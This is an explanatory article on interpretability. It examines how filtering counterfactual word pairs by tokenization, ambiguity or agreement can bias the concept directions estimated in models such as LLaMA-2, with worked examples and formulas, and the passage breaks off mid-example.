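# Selection bias from filtering the word pairs that define concept directions in language models

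## What are counterfactual word pairs, and why are they filtered?

A language model works with vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to find which of these vectors correspond to ideas people can name, such as gender, tense or the language of a text. One common method uses pairs of words, such as man and woman, king and queen, or actor and actress. Researchers subtract the vector of the first word in each pair from the vector of the second, then average the results. The average should point in the direction the model uses to encode gender. Researchers call these counterfactual pairs because ideally the two words differ only in the concept of interest.

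Few real pairs meet that ideal, so before averaging, researchers filter out the pairs that look likely to distort the result. This may give a cleaner estimate of the concept, but it may also narrow the estimate to the concept as it appears in the remaining words.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions in a space of vectors is called the linear representation hypothesis. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, king minus queen is close to man minus woman. The name spread much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers use the hypothesis as a working assumption, so the details of how people estimate a direction matter more than they used to.

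### From a vector to a word

Models do not handle words as such. They handle tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary, and a token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. LLaMA-2-7B, the Meta model behind much of the work on word pairs, has 32,000 tokens. For every token y the model has an unembedding vector, γ(y), of 4,096 numbers. It also turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x) of the same length. To score a token as the next one, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

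P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens, with vectors γ(king) = (1, 0), γ(queen) = (1, −1) and γ(bread) = (−1, 1). A context vector of (2, 1) gives king a score of 2, queen 1 and bread −1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives king a probability of about 70.5 per cent, queen 26 per cent and bread 3.5 per cent.

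Now compare only king and queen. The sum under the fraction is the same for both, so it cancels, and what remains is

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

In the toy example, the difference vector is (0, −1). With the context (2, 1), the formula gives −1, and queen is 0.37 times as likely as king. If the context changes to (2, −1), as it might after a mention of a woman, the formula gives +1, and queen is 2.7 times as likely as king. The relative probability of the two words depends on the context only through the difference vector, which is why researchers subtract one word's vector from the other's.

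### The direction of a concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this into a definition. A concept, for them, is anything about the output that one could change in isolation. They give it two values in a fixed order, as in male⇒female. Write dᵢ for the difference vector of the i-th counterfactual pair. The concept has a direction v in unembedding space if, for every pair,

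dᵢ = αᵢ v, with αᵢ > 0

The multiple αᵢ can vary from pair to pair, but it must be positive, so that all the differences point in the same direction. If king and queen differ by (0, −1) and man and woman by (0, −2), both differences are positive multiples of (0, −1) and the definition holds. A pair that differs by (1, −1) would violate it. When the definition holds, the same vector works for every pair. Its inner product with a context vector shows whether the model gives the male or the female word a higher probability, whether the words are king and queen or the French roi and reine.

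This strict requirement presupposes pairs that differ in only one respect. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model in which each token is assumed to fix the value of every concept, so that for any concept one can find two tokens that differ only in that concept. They make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it might not hold in a real model. Real vocabularies contain many tokens with several meanings and many words with no exact counterpart.

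Real difference vectors therefore point only roughly the same way, and one has to estimate the direction. Park and colleagues take the mean of the n difference vectors and scale it to length one:

m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, and v = m / ‖m‖

There are good reasons to estimate a concept direction with the simple mean of the pairs' differences. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that when all pairs differ by the same constant vector, the mean recovers that vector exactly, while rival methods often do not. When the differences vary, averaging reduces the effect of individual words' quirks. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, identified sensitivity to such quirks as the general problem with using one pair's difference, and found that simple averaging over several pairs gave better answers to analogy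 questions. However, averaging does not remove a quirk that most of the pairs share, so that quirk remains in the estimate.

### Which angles count

Scaling a vector to length one requires a way to measure length, and comparing two concepts requires a way to measure angles. The training objective gives no reason to prefer the ordinary measures, because it depends only on the model's output probabilities. If we stretch or skew all the unembedding vectors and apply the compensating change to the context vectors, those probabilities stay exactly the same, but the angle between two directions can change from 90 degrees to 40.

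Park and colleagues settle it with a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can set each of them freely, whatever the value of the other. Language and gender qualify: king, queen, roi and reine fill all four combinations of English or French with male or female. English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, since no single word can make both changes at once. A causal inner product is then a measure of angle under which causally separable concepts stand at right angles. To find one, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Their choice is

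⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, a table of how widely the vectors spread along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The inverse divides that spread out. Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) look nearly parallel to the ordinary measure, with a cosine of 0.98. Under the causal inner product the shared first dimension contributes 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 and the second contributes −1, so the total is zero and the vectors are at right angles.

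The correction matters for word frequency. Park and colleagues included the concept frequent⇒infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". Under the ordinary inner product, its direction in LLaMA-2 overlaps with the directions of many concepts that should be separate from it. The causal inner product reduces these overlaps considerably.

Right angles alone are weak evidence, however. As Lee and colleagues point out, later work found that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces of thousands of dimensions, and that dividing out the spread can make random vectors nearly perpendicular too. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) concede this in *When Language Representations Interact*, which applies the same inner product to 28 contrasts between languages. They look instead at which pairs of concepts are not perpendicular.

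The same matrix links word pairs to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal state to change what it writes. In Park and colleagues' theory, multiplying the concept direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector that, when added to the context vector, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but doesn't affect the choice between "king" and "King". Any error in the estimated direction carries over into the steering vector, because the steering vector is computed from that direction.

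### Three kinds of filter

Counterfactual pairs define the concept directions, so the directions depend on the quality of the pairs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which added eight sets of counterfactual pairs to the 27 already in use, calls building such pairs inherently challenging and warns that they may not meet the ideal of changing one concept while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers usually respond by filtering the pairs, and the filters come in three kinds.

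One filter keeps only words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". Each piece has an unembedding vector but the whole word doesn't, so its difference from "prince" can't be computed. Park and colleagues leave such pairs out, which is partly why they estimate male⇒female from just 11 pairs. Work on newer models still uses this filter. Marinov and colleagues keep only single-token translation pairs in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and *Concepts Whisper* (2026) builds its unembedding directions from single-token pairs in four other small models.

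Word pairs are also filtered to keep only unambiguous words. Park and colleagues took most of their English pairs from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which contains word pairs for 40 relations. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced this set to test older word vectors. An earlier test set used walk and walks as an example of verb forms, although both are also nouns. For grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues therefore excluded every word that WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists under more than one part of speech. They kept ambiguous words for relations of meaning. WordNet lists dog and cat as both nouns and verbs, but aardvark only as a noun, so a list of unambiguous animal names would consist mostly of rare words.

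Tokenization adds another source of ambiguity. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens in LLaMA-2, but the model also uses those tokens as pieces of "basalt", "basilica" and "estuary". Several unrelated words therefore share the vector for "bas". Park and colleagues say they could not deal with this ambiguity and that it adds a lot of noise to their results.

The remaining kind of filter uses the vectors themselves and keeps the pairs that agree with the others. Sociologists who study culture through word vectors can measure this agreement with PairDir, a score Boutyline and Johnston proposed in 2023. Cultural Cartography's online tutorial, *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, adds one candidate pair at a time to an existing set, computes how well the candidate fits, and sorts the candidates by score. The tutorial's candidates were random, and the best pair, vomitous and dense, scored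 only 0.057. With sensible candidates, a researcher would keep the highest-scoring pairs and discard the rest.

Anyone who works in unembedding space has to apply the single-token rule, because a word that isn't a single token has no vector there, so its pair has no difference to average. The only way to avoid the rule is to change the method, for instance by reading vectors from inside the model after it has processed the whole word. Dropping ambiguous words and dropping pairs that disagree are both optional. Gladkova and colleagues dropped ambiguous words for grammar but not for meaning, and Park and colleagues averaged every pair they had, whether or not it agreed with the others.

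### Cleaner or narrower

In the earlier toy example, the differences (0, −1) and (0, −2) average to (0, −1.5), which points straight down. Adding a third pair whose difference is (−1, −1) moves the mean to (−0.33, −1.33), about 14 degrees off the vertical. Dropping that pair makes the mean point straight down again.

Whether filtering was a good idea depends on what the first number represents. It may represent how common a word is, with the third pair matching a common male word with a rare female one. In that case, the tilt was contamination, a component of the direction that comes from something other than gender, and the filter removed it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the direction along which a model declines to answer, describes the same problem with sets of prompts, where any unintended difference between the two sides of the comparison can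 end up in the computed direction.

But the first number may just as well encode a part of gender that appears in, say, occupation names and not in kinship terms. In that case, only the third pair carried it, and the filter narrowed the concept by removing that pair. The vector that points straight down is then an accurate direction for part of the concept, but it is labeled as the whole. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the remaining pairs agree perfectly in both.

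Statisticians call the second possibility selection bias, which means that the cases analyzed differ systematically from the cases the analysis is meant to describe. Suppose a company asks its 1,000 managers how many hours they work. Half work 40 hours a week and half work 60, so the true average is 50. The busier managers have less time for questionnaires, so only 100 of them reply, compared with 400 of the others. The average of the replies is 44. A survey of 10,000 managers with the same habits would also give 44, and the larger sample would make the company more confident in the wrong figure. If every manager had replied and the post office had lost half the replies at random, the company would have had fewer answers but no reason to expect their average to be too low or too high.

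The bias came from the link between a manager's hours and the chance of a reply. For word pairs, the corresponding link is between the properties that get a pair through the filter and the direction of its difference vector.

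## Which words survive the filters?

Most of the English word pairs that Park and colleagues averaged had been selected twice. In 2016, Gladkova and colleagues chose the words for the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Seven years later, Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both words were single tokens in LLaMA-2. Neither group was trying to draw a representative sample of English, and neither needed one for its purposes.

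### Fifty pairs per relation

Gladkova and colleagues divided BATS into four types of relation: inflection (student, students), derivation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms and antonyms, and facts about the world, such as countries and their capitals. Each type has ten relations, with 50 word pairs in each. Pairs of male and female words count as facts about the world.

For inflection and derivation, words with several parts of speech were dropped first, and then the 50 most frequent remaining pairs were kept. Frequency was measured in a collection of about five billion words from Wikipedia and two other large corpora.

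The order of these steps affects which verbs are chosen. A list of frequent English verbs would include many that are also nouns, such as run, talk and drink. The part-of-speech rule removes these, and the next most frequent verbs take their places. The examples that Gladkova and colleagues print include follow, allow, provide, continue and argue, which are common but generally more abstract than run and drink. A past-tense direction estimated from such a list is probably based on few verbs for everyday physical actions.

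The rule also misses ambiguity within a single part of speech. "Organ" would pass because it is always a noun, although it can mean an instrument or a part of the body. Gladkova and colleagues claim only to have reduced ambiguity, since a big corpus will contain creative uses of almost any word.

For relations of meaning, the rule would have left too many rare words, so they removed only the clearest cases of ambiguity. For example, they left the prophet Muhammad out of a list of people and their occupations because many people share his name. They collected the words for these relations from earlier test sets, Wikipedia and other websites, and based the male–female list on an older test set from Google.

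Anyone who compares a tense direction with a gender direction is therefore comparing words that passed different tests.

### What LLaMA-2's vocabulary left

Park and colleagues say in their main text that BATS defines 22 of their 27 concepts, but by the breakdown in their appendix it defines only 18. ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for eight of the other nine: small⇒big, pronoun⇒possessive, lower⇒upper case, frequent⇒infrequent and the four language pairs. The country⇒capital pairs come from a separate file of world capitals.

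The table shows the number of pairs used for each of the 18 and the one published example. The last column compares that number with the 50 pairs in a BATS list.

| Relation | Printed example | Pairs used | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb⇒past | accept, accepted | 47 | 94% |
| -ing form⇒past | adding, added | 34 | 68% |
| verb⇒third person | accept, accepts | 32 | 64% |
| verb⇒-ing form | add, adding | 31 | 62% |
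| third person⇒past | adds, added | 29 | 58% |
| -ing form⇒third person | adding, adds | 27 | 54% |
| adjective⇒comparative | bad, worse | 19 | 38% |
| adjective⇒superlative | bad, worst | 9 | 18% |
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 | see below |
| adjective⇒adverb in -ly | according, accordingly | 18 | 36% |
| verb⇒noun in -er | begin, beginner | 14 | 28% |
| verb⇒noun in -ment | agree, agreement | 11 | 22% |
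| verb⇒noun in -tion | compile, compilation | 8 | 16% |
| verb⇒adjective in -able | accept, acceptable | 6 | 12% |
| adjective⇒un + adjective | able, unable | 5 | 10% |
| thing⇒color | ant, black | 21 | 42% |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 | 26% |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 | 22% |

There are 63 plural pairs, more than the 50 in a single BATS list. BATS has two lists of plurals, one for regular nouns and one for nouns whose spelling changes, such as wife and wives. If Park and colleagues used both, they kept 63 of 100 pairs.

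The shares for meaning relations are also approximate. Gladkova and colleagues accept several correct answers for some words, such as seats and other parts for "bus". If Park and colleagues treated each answer as a separate candidate, they started with more than 50 pairs and kept a smaller share than the table shows.

With those reservations, about 398 of 950 pairs survived, or 42 per cent. The survival rate is about 58 per cent for inflection, 21 per cent for derivation and 30 per cent for meaning, so the overall figure is misleading for most of the concepts.

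### Why common words become tokens

The pattern makes sense given how people build vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters and repeatedly adds a new item to the vocabulary by merging the two neighboring items that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose a small text contains the word *fair* 90 times and *unfair* 10 times. The letter sequences *fa*, *ai* and *ir* each occur 100 times, so three merges turn *fair* into a single token. *Unfair* now consists of *u*, *n* and *fair*. It needs two more merges, each joining items that occur together only 10 times. If the vocabulary fills up first, only *fair* has its own vector, and a filter that requires single-token words removes the pair.

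Both words of a pair have to be single tokens, so whether a pair survives usually depends on the rarer word. Comparatives and superlatives are formed from the same sort of adjective, but 19 pairs survive with the comparative and only 9 with the superlative. Pairs with past forms survive unusually often, perhaps because English mostly uses one form for both the past tense ("she accepted") and the participle ("she has accepted"), which makes that form more common.

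The frequent pairs that survive the filter are not always typical examples of their concept. With animals, the filter does seem to keep the typical examples and lose only the less typical ones, since "dog" is both a more common word and a more typical animal than "aardvark". But some of the printed pairs that survive are poor examples of their relation. "According" appears mostly in the phrase "according to", and "accordingly" often means "therefore", so the pair hardly shows how "quick" relates to "quickly". "Bad" and "worse" are frequent, but "worse" is an irregular comparative.

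Irregular spelling may not matter much, because the model has a separate vector for each token regardless of spelling. The difference between the vectors for "bad" and "worse" could point the same way as the difference between those for "strong" and "stronger". A shift in meaning, as with "accordingly", is more worrying. Frequency alone doesn't guarantee that a pair is typical.

### Pairs from a chatbot

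The eight concepts from ChatGPT-4 did not go through the BATS procedure, so their words were not checked against WordNet or ranked by corpus frequency as part of it. Park and colleagues report how many pairs they used for each concept, from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive to 46 for English⇒French, but not how many ChatGPT-4 generated, so the survival rate for these concepts can't be calculated.

A chatbot asked for examples probably favors common words, since it writes by choosing likely tokens. Its lists would then lose few pairs to the single-token filter, because they left out rare words from the start. A high survival rate would not reveal this earlier selection. This explanation is only a plausible guess about these lists. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), which also used language models to propose words, warns that the models' biases can pass into the resulting concepts.

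Some of the printed examples have a more visible problem because the paired words differ in more than one respect. The example for frequent⇒infrequent is bad and terrible, but terrible is stronger as well as rarer. BATS separates these differences by listing exact synonyms (sofa, couch) apart from words that differ in intensity (cry, scream). The example for small⇒big is brief and long, which differ in duration.

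The French⇒German example, ami and Freund, changes the case of the first letter along with the language, because German capitalizes nouns and French doesn't. Park and colleagues found that their lower⇒upper direction overlaps with every language direction except French⇒Spanish, and they suggest these spelling rules as the reason. Both words in such a pair can be single tokens with one clear meaning, so neither a token filter nor an ambiguity filter would remove the pair.

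To test the language directions, Park and colleagues took more word pairs from a public translation dictionary. They kept only pairs in which each word is the other's top translation and, again, both words are single tokens. The test words had therefore passed the same single-token filter as the words that defined the directions, so a direction that failed on words of several tokens could still have passed this test.

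### The male and female words

Gender is a good concept to examine pair by pair because the list is short and its words are familiar. Park and colleagues used 11 male⇒female pairs but printed only one, actor and actress. Their other results show a little more about which words could have been on the list.

In one experiment, Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 towards female and recorded the five most likely next tokens. Queen, woman, lady, wife and female all appear in the results as single tokens. The fragments "em" and "r" also appear, which they explain as the beginnings of words such as emperor and ruler. If emperor splits in this way, the pair emperor and empress is filtered out even if empress is a single token. Prince and princess are filtered out because princess is not a single token.

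The BATS list also seems to include animals. A set of quiz questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, draws on the BATS files and includes the pair stallion and mare.

Hugging Face also hosts a longer male–female list, separate from BATS, which gives an idea of the kinds of pairs that filters could remove. Some pairs have unrelated forms, such as brother and sister or nephew and niece. In others, the female word is the male word with an ending, as in baron and baroness. Others are compounds, such as chairman and chairwoman.

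The single-token filter should keep family words and general words for people but remove many titles and occupations. Brother and sister are both short, common words. Baroness, like unfair in the earlier example, is longer and less common than its partner, and so is chairwoman. Some occupation pairs still pass, such as actor and actress. Running the whole list through the tokenizer would be an easy way to measure the loss.

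Even if this expectation is right, we can't tell from the survival counts whether losing pairs like baron and baroness narrows the concept or makes it less confounded with word frequency, because the male word in these pairs is also more common than the female one.

Some pairs on the longer list are doubtful for other reasons. "Priest" and "nun" name different roles, and "governesses" are private teachers, not female "governors". A part-of-speech check would let both pairs through. To catch them, someone has to read the list or look for pairs whose difference vectors are unlike the rest.

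### Why the two filters conflict

A researcher might reasonably require each word to be a single token and unambiguous. Together, these filters can remove most of the familiar pairs for a concept such as gender. Man, father, mother and husband are also verbs, as in "man a desk" or "husband their money", so a strict part-of-speech rule would remove man and woman, father and mother, and husband and wife. It would keep baron and baroness, but the single-token filter would probably remove that pair.

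The conflict is general because single-token words are mostly common words, for the reasons given above, and common words tend to have more uses. Gladkova and colleagues give this tendency as their reason for allowing ambiguous words in the meaning lists. In the first half of the twentieth century, the linguist George Zipf described how frequent words tend to be short and to have more meanings.

Zheng and Shani provide some evidence from recent models, which they trained to predict meanings as well as tokens. To do this, they sorted English words into 9,061 concepts, each a set of words that can replace one another in some context, such as safety, protection and security. This differs from the use of "concept" for a contrast like male⇒female. A word can belong to many concepts, depending on its meanings and the words around it.

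In Llama's vocabulary, tokens that belong to at least one concept belong to 11.9 on average. Safety belongs to 9, protection to 22 and care to 45. These figures overstate how ambiguous the words are. Zheng and Shani also count a token as a member when it is the first piece of a longer word, and 12 of care's 45 memberships come only from words such as careworn and carefree. Their concepts also overlap, so the remaining 33 memberships don't represent 33 separate senses.

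Falcon3, a model family from Abu Dhabi, has more whole English words in its vocabulary and a lower average, 8.3. A lower average would be expected if the additional words are rarer and have fewer meanings. But part of the drop occurs simply because a word like "carefree" stops adding a membership to "care" once it has its own token. The comparison is consistent with the link between frequency and ambiguity but doesn't prove it.

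The conflict between the two filters can leave few pairs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a concept has 100 candidate pairs, 50 common and 50 rare. A token filter alone keeps 45 of them, 40 common and 5 rare. An ambiguity filter alone keeps 50, 10 common and 40 rare. If the filters were unrelated, using both would keep 45 per cent of those 50, or about 22 pairs. But most of the pairs that pass the token filter are common, and the ambiguity filter removes four out of five common pairs. Using both therefore keeps 8 common pairs and 4 rare ones, a total of 12, which is about half the number expected from unrelated filters.

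Rules like these apply to each pair separately, so their order doesn't affect which pairs pass both. Order does matter when a researcher fills a quota, as Gladkova and colleagues did with their 50 most frequent pairs. They removed ambiguous words first and could then go further down the ranking until the list was full. Someone working with LLaMA-2 could likewise collect verbs until 50 single-token pairs had passed.

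Replacing the pairs that a filter removes works for verbs because there are so many verbs. It works much less well for gender, where there are few pairs and a researcher soon reaches rare words like marquis and marchioness. Even when replacement restores the number of pairs, it doesn't bring back a kind of pair that the filter removes, because the replacements have to pass the same filter.

### Do most concepts keep a word?

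The single-token filter may matter less than it seems, because it rarely removes every word for a concept. Zheng and Shani found that 8,926 of their 9,061 concepts (98.5 per cent) keep at least one single-token word in Llama's vocabulary. The number is the same for Qwen2.5 and rises to 9,029 for Falcon3.

The 9,061 concepts contain 49,387 different words, of which only 14,836 (30 per cent) are single tokens for Llama and 23,992 (49 per cent) are single tokens for Falcon3. A filter can therefore keep at least one word for almost every concept while removing most of the words that express these concepts.

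The two results are compatible because the concepts are large, and half of them have 20 words or more. If each word had an independent 30 per cent chance of being a single token, the chance that all 20 words in a concept split would be 0.7^20, or about 0.08 per cent. The actual share of concepts that lose every word is higher, at 1.5 per cent, which isn't surprising because the smallest concepts have only two words and rare words often have rare synonyms.

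A counterfactual pair needs two particular words. If the tokenizer splits "princess", "lady" can't replace it beside "prince" without changing more than gender. If each word again had an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving, only 9 per cent of pairs would survive. In practice the figure is higher, because the two words of a pair tend to be common or rare together and lists like BATS already favor frequent words. Still, the 98.5 per cent figure doesn't apply to estimating a direction from pairs.

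The choice of words also raises the coverage figure. Zheng and Shani built the concepts from 5,939 frequent words, chosen because each word's uses fell into several groups. Frequent words are the most likely to be single tokens, so a set of concepts built from rare words would probably keep fewer representatives.

They also collected nouns, verbs and adjectives in sentences from educational web pages. Of these occurrences, 76.5 per cent were of words that split in Llama's vocabulary, and about 61 per cent were of words that split in Falcon3's. They took at most 25 occurrences of each word, so a very common word counts no more than a moderately rare one. In ordinary text, common words would make up most of the occurrences, and a smaller share would split.

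The choice of denominator can change the survival rate even more than this. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) report in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that, for most models, single-token words make up under 1 per cent of the entries in a multilingual WordNet. A survival rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of concepts, dictionary entries, pairs or words in a text.

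Larger vocabularies keep more words whole, but how many more is uncertain. Zheng and Shani's study uses Llama models that Meta released in 2024, which have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, four times as many as LLaMA-2. Their tokenizer still splits seven in ten of the concept words. Llama keeps 14,836 of these words whole and Qwen2.5 keeps 14,829, while Falcon3 keeps about 9,000 more. The words in the BATS pairs are more frequent than the concept words, so a considerably larger share of them might stay whole. Recounting the BATS pairs with the newer tokenizers would settle this.

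Such a count would have to account for the space before each word. Llama has a single token for "safety" when a space comes before it, as it normally does in a sentence. Without the space, it splits into "s" and "afety". Zheng and Shani check every word with the space. A filter that checked words without it would reject "safety", so comparing the two survival rates would measure a difference in the filters, not in the models.

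## When does dropping pairs change the direction, and when only its precision?

Dropping four pairs out of five doesn't change the direction if the fifth points the same way as the rest, as it always does under the strict definition that Park and colleagues use. Every difference vector is then a positive multiple of one vector v, so the mean of any selection of pairs is too. Suppose three pairs differ by v, 2v and 6v. The mean of all three is 3v and the mean of the first two is 1.5v, and both give the same direction when scaled to length one. A researcher could keep only common words, or only words that begin with *b*, and the result wouldn't change.

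A researcher can test this definition by estimating the direction from family words and again from job titles, or from ambiguous words and again from unambiguous ones. If the definition holds, the estimates coincide. If they don't, either the concept has no single direction or some of the pairs differ in more than the concept. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the pairs may share the same flaw. For instance, if every female word on the list is rarer than its male partner, that difference in frequency can tilt all the estimates the same way, so that they coincide but are wrong.

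Park and colleagues ran a mild version of this test. They left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the others, and measured how far the missing pair's difference vector extended along it. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. In 26 of their 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with the direction substantially better than the random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as bus and seats. The averaging formula also gives a direction for thing⇒part, because any list of vectors has a mean, whether or not the vectors point the same way.

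The result supports a common direction "up to some noise", as Park and colleagues put it. But aligning better than random pairs is a much weaker condition than pointing in exactly the same direction. Each left-out pair had also passed the same filters as the pairs used to predict it, so the test can't show how well they would predict the kinds of pairs that the filters removed.

In an idealized setting, the difference vectors for a concept point in nearly the same direction. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts, where pairs that differ in exactly one concept exist by construction. The difference vectors for a concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more with one another. With Park and colleagues' word pairs in LLaMA-2, they found only what they call "nontrivial alignment". They suggest that the cosines may be lower in LLaMA-2 because natural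 language is complex and because an abstract concept may take up more than one dimension. The choice of pairs can therefore matter in a real model.

### How far a filter moves the mean

Take a list of candidate pairs. Write d for a pair's difference vector, and let s be 1 if the filter keeps the pair and 0 if it drops it. The average of s over the list is the survival rate, p. Then

mean of kept pairs − mean of all pairs = Cov(d, s) / p

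The derivation is short. For a kept pair, s·d is the difference vector, and for a dropped pair it is zero. The average of s·d over the whole list is therefore p times the mean of the kept pairs. Dividing by p gives the mean of the kept pairs, and subtracting the mean of all pairs leaves

[mean(s·d) − p · mean(d)] / p

The expression in brackets is the definition of the covariance between d and s.

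Since d is a vector, the covariance is a vector too, with one number for each dimension. The number is positive if the kept pairs tend to have higher values in that dimension than the dropped ones, negative if lower, and zero if survival is unrelated to that dimension.

The earlier survey of managers works the same way, with hours in place of a vector. The true average was 50 hours, and half of the 1,000 managers replied, so p is 0.5. If everyone who didn't reply is counted as zero, the average of the reported hours is (400 × 40 + 100 × 60) / 1,000 = 22. The covariance is 22 − 0.5 × 50 = −3. Dividing by 0.5 gives −6, the difference between the respondents' average of 44 hours and the true average of 50.

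Dividing by p makes it look as if a low survival rate always magnifies the error, but the covariance also depends on p. Rewriting the formula in terms of a correlation makes the effect of p clearer. In any one dimension,

shift = correlation between d and s × standard deviation of d × √((1 − p) / p)

For verb⇒past, where filtering by LLaMA-2's vocabulary kept 94 per cent of the pairs, the square root is about 0.25. For adjective⇒un + adjective, where it kept 10 per cent, the square root is 3. If the pairs of both concepts varied equally, and being kept had the same correlation with their values, filtering would move the mean 12 times as far for the second concept as for the first. This is a reason to trust the inflection concepts more than the derivation concepts, unless that correlation is weaker in the derivation lists.

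Neither formula depends on the number of pairs, so starting with 5,000 candidates instead of 50 gives the same shift if the filter drops the same kinds of pairs at the same rates.

A shift in the mean changes the direction only if part of the shift is perpendicular to the mean. A shift along the mean changes only its length, and scaling to length one removes that change. This is what happens under the strict definition. For example, a filter that favors pairs with long difference vectors might move the mean from 3v to 4v, but the direction is still v.

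To compute the covariance, a researcher needs the difference vectors of the dropped pairs. These are available for pairs dropped by an ambiguity filter. For example, "man" and "woman" have unembedding vectors even if a strict part-of-speech rule rejects them. Pairs dropped by the single-token filter have no difference vectors in unembedding space, so researchers can't measure the filter's effect there, even though they can't avoid using it.

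### Fewer pairs, more noise

If a filter drops pairs without regard to their direction, the covariance is zero on average. In any particular list it won't be exactly zero, because the kept pairs have quirks that the dropped pairs would have helped to cancel.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each difference vector is u plus noise, where u is the true concept direction, with length one, and each pair's noise points in an independent random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/64. The noise vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular to u and to one another, so the squared length of a sum of these vectors is approximately the sum of their squared lengths.

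If a single pair has a cosine of 0.3 with u, its noise must be about 3.2 times as long as u, with a squared length of 10.1. Averaging n pairs leaves u unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by n, so

cosine of the mean with u = 1 / √(1 + 10.1 / n)

The table gives the result for several list sizes. The third column, which is the square of the second, shows how well two separate lists of the same size would agree. The last column is explained below.

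| Pairs in the mean | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two such means | Contamination that justifies cutting 50 pairs to this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.83 | none |

If Park and colleagues' 5 pairs for adjective⇒un + adjective were as noisy as these invented ones, the direction for that concept would be rather poor even without bias.

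According to the third column, two uncontaminated lists of 11 pairs drawn from the same words would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.52. With pairs this noisy, a gender direction estimated from family words and another estimated from job titles would be expected to have a cosine of 0.52 even if gender had only one direction. A researcher who found that value might mistake it for evidence of two.

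Comparing the kept pairs with the full list overstates how well they agree, because the noise of the kept pairs is in both means. The mean of 11 pairs and the mean of the 50 pairs that include them would have a cosine of about 0.79, and part of that comes from the shared noise. It is better to compare the kept pairs with the dropped ones, since the two sets have no pairs in common.

Random filters provide a standard for that comparison. If a filter keeps 11 of 50 pairs, a researcher can compute the cosine between the mean of the 11 and the mean of the other 39, then randomly divide the 50 pairs into groups of 11 and 39 a thousand times and compute the cosine each time. In the constructed example, the random divisions would give about 0.64. If the real filter also gives about 0.64, there is no sign that it selected for direction. If it gives 0.3 and almost no random division gives a value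 that low, the kept and dropped pairs point in different directions. This is the earlier test of the strict definition, with an allowance for noise.

With the random divisions, we also don't need to assume that the noise is independent across pairs, which it probably isn't in real lists. If several pairs share a quirk, such as half the female words ending in *-ess*, averaging cancels less of the noise than the table suggests.

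### When a smaller, cleaner list is better

Filters are supposed to remove contamination, and doing so can outweigh the loss of precision. Suppose the mean of all 50 pairs contains contamination perpendicular to u, and cutting the list to 11 pairs removes it completely. With all 50 pairs, the squared length of everything that isn't the concept is 0.20 from noise plus the squared length of the contamination. With 11 pairs it is 0.92, all from noise. The shorter list is better only if the contamination's squared length is more than 0.72, which makes its length more than about 0.85 times the concept's.

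That is a lot of contamination. If only the 39 dropped pairs were contaminated, each would need even more, about 1.09 times the length of the concept, because the 11 clean pairs dilute it in the mean. The required amount is higher still if the filter removes only part of the contamination.

A lighter filter is much easier to justify. Cutting 50 pairs to 40 is worthwhile if it removes contamination more than 0.22 times the concept's length. This suggests removing a few clearly bad pairs, such as priest and nun, before considering a rule that removes most of the list. The thresholds depend on the invented noise level. With less noise, losing pairs reduces precision less, so harsh filters are easier to justify.

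### The same shift with different meanings

In the next example there is no noise, and the filter does select for direction. Suppose half of the male⇒female pairs are family words and half are job titles. Every pair contains the shared direction u. The family words also contain a component k, and the job titles a component e:

family words: d = u + 0.8k
job titles: d = u + 0.8e

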